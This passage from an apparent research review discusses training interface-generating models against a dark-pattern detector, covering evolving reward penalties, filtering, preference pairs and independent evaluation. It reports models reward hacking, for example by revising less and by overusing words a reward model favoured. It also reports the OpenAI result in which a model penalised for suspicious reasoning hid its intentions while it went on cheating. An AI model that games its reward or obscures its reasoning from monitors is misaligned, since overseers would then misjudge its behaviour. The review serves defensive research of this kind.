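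Li, Zhang and colleagues encountered reward hacking while training a model that could ask for feedback and revise a page. Some revisions made the page worse, and when the researchers penalised those, the model learned to revise less often. They dropped the penalty and instead discarded any revision that didn't beat the best version so far. Similarly, a model penalised for manipulative sign-up forms could learn to produce fewer forms instead of making them fairer.

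In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues reported a more flexible countermeasure in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained models to write counselling replies and short stories, using rewards from a reward model, which learns from examples which of two answers people prefer. When they used this reward alone, its score kept rising, but quality on a separate test improved and then declined. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic".

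Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reviews 32 recent answers for habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can add one penalty to the list. A second model checks every new answer against the list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5 points. A penalty comes off the list when no answer triggers it. The reward has the same form as the equation above, except that D changes during training.

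| | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best score | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, final score | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Stories, best score | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, final score | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The language model that wrote the penalties also scored the counselling test, which could have favoured Dynalize. But the difference in final scores was slightly larger with a judge model from another developer, at 4.06 against 3.54. Stopping the ordinary training at its best point would have avoided most of the decline, though a developer would need a reliable outside test to identify that point.

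Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs of answers illustrating the bad habits to its original 30,000 or so examples and retrained it. Its accuracy on test data hardly changed (78.5% before, 78.6% after), and the next training run exploited it again, mostly through different habits. Retraining a dark-pattern detector on the misdirection it missed could have the same result. The detector's accuracy on a fixed test set wouldn't show how well it works when a model is trained against it.

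Evolving penalties might work for web pages. One bright button is harmless, but a model that reads 32 pages might notice that nearly all of them now have a faint decline link. However, the method can only penalise patterns that have already appeared and that the model reading the pages can recognise. If that model, like the detector, is bad at comparing the prominence of two buttons, it will miss the same cases.

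### Penalising what a model writes about its design

A developer might also want to penalise a model for writing in its reasoning that a red button creates urgency. An experiment at OpenAI suggests this is risky. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had one language model look for signs of cheating in the written reasoning of another that was learning to code. When they also penalised the second model for such signs, it learned to hide its intentions and often kept cheating. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

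By analogy, a penalty on design explanations could teach a model to call its red button "warm" without changing the button. The analogy is imperfect because the OpenAI experiment involved reasoning that a model writes while it works on a task, whereas a design explanation answers a question about the result. But the risk is greatest for labels that depend on explanations, such as the many cases of colour psychology in Chen and colleagues' audit. If a detector used the explanation as evidence, a model could avoid the label by changing a few words.

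It therefore seems safer to calculate the reward from the page alone and keep the explanations for auditors, although training could still affect the explanations. In the story-writing experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the reward model never scored the reasoning, but without the evolving penalties, the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

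### Filtering and preference pairs

A developer could instead use the detector before training, to remove flagged pages from the examples the model learns to imitate. Yoon and colleagues describe an earlier system of this kind, UICoder (2024), which learned to write app interfaces from its own output after automatic checks removed poor examples.

Using the detector to filter training examples puts less pressure on its weak points, because the model isn't rewarded for producing manipulative pages that the detector misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 example pages include 200 with guilt-tripping links, 200 with misdirection and 600 that are clean. The detector flags 95% of the guilt-tripping pages, 40% of the misdirection pages and 5% of the clean ones. Removing the flagged pages leaves 700, of which 10 have guilt-tripping links and 120 have misdirection. The share with misdirection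 falls from 20% to 17%. It would rise only if the detector caught fewer than about 28% of the misdirection pages. Repeating the process on the model's own output, as UICoder does, could bring back some of the pressure.

WebGen-R1's training data would be a good place to try filtering. Before reinforcement learning, Jiang and colleagues trained their model on 600 websites written by GPT-4.1, and this step alone raised its pass rate on the interactive tests from 2% to 20%. In Chen and colleagues' main audit, GPT-4.1 put dark patterns in more than half of its shop components, so any shops among the 600 sites probably contain some too.

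Developers could also train a model on preference pairs, each containing two versions of a page, to make it more likely to write the preferred version. For example, a developer could take a clean page, add misdirection to a copy and mark the clean version as preferred. The developer already knows which version contains the misdirection, so the label doesn't depend on a detector. This makes pairs especially useful for patterns that detectors miss.

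Planted patterns may be more blatant than those that models write on their own, and the "clean" page may contain a dark pattern that nobody noticed. Direct preference optimisation, a common technique, trains the model on the pairs themselves. If a developer instead uses the pairs to build a reward model and then trains against it, reward hacking becomes possible again.

### Keeping a separate detector for evaluation

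Whichever method a developer chooses, the detector used in training can't provide a fair test of the result. Li, Zhang and colleagues used one model for training and another for testing, whereas the accessibility and website-building experiments each used the same judge for both. A second detector is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two small models trained on the same kind of planted pages could both miss faint decline links, so a browser agent or a group of human coders would make a better check. The developer should also use the second detector sparingly, because it loses some of its independence if it is used to choose which of many trained versions to release.

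### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would be to train several copies of one model. One copy would learn from task quality alone, and others from task quality minus the detector's score, with a different weight on the score for each. Further copies would use evolving penalties, filtered examples or preference pairs. All the copies would receive the same requests, some neutral and some with a sales goal, each listing the features the page must have.

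People who didn't know which copy had written a page would then label its dark patterns without reading any explanation from the model. They would count each pattern separately and record missing features. Training on the detector's score would have made the pages fairer if guilt-tripping links became rarer and misdirection and missing features did not increase. If misdirection rose as the score improved, the model would have learned to exploit the detector.

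Detecting a rise in misdirection from 20% to 30% of pages would take about 290 labelled pages per copy. The researchers would also need to repeat each training run, because the results of a single run could differ by chance. The computing needs are modest by the field's standards, because the accessibility model and the website-building model were both trained on eight graphics processors. Labelling would probably take longer, since comparing six copies would already require about 1,700 labelled pages, more than Chen and colleagues' main audit.
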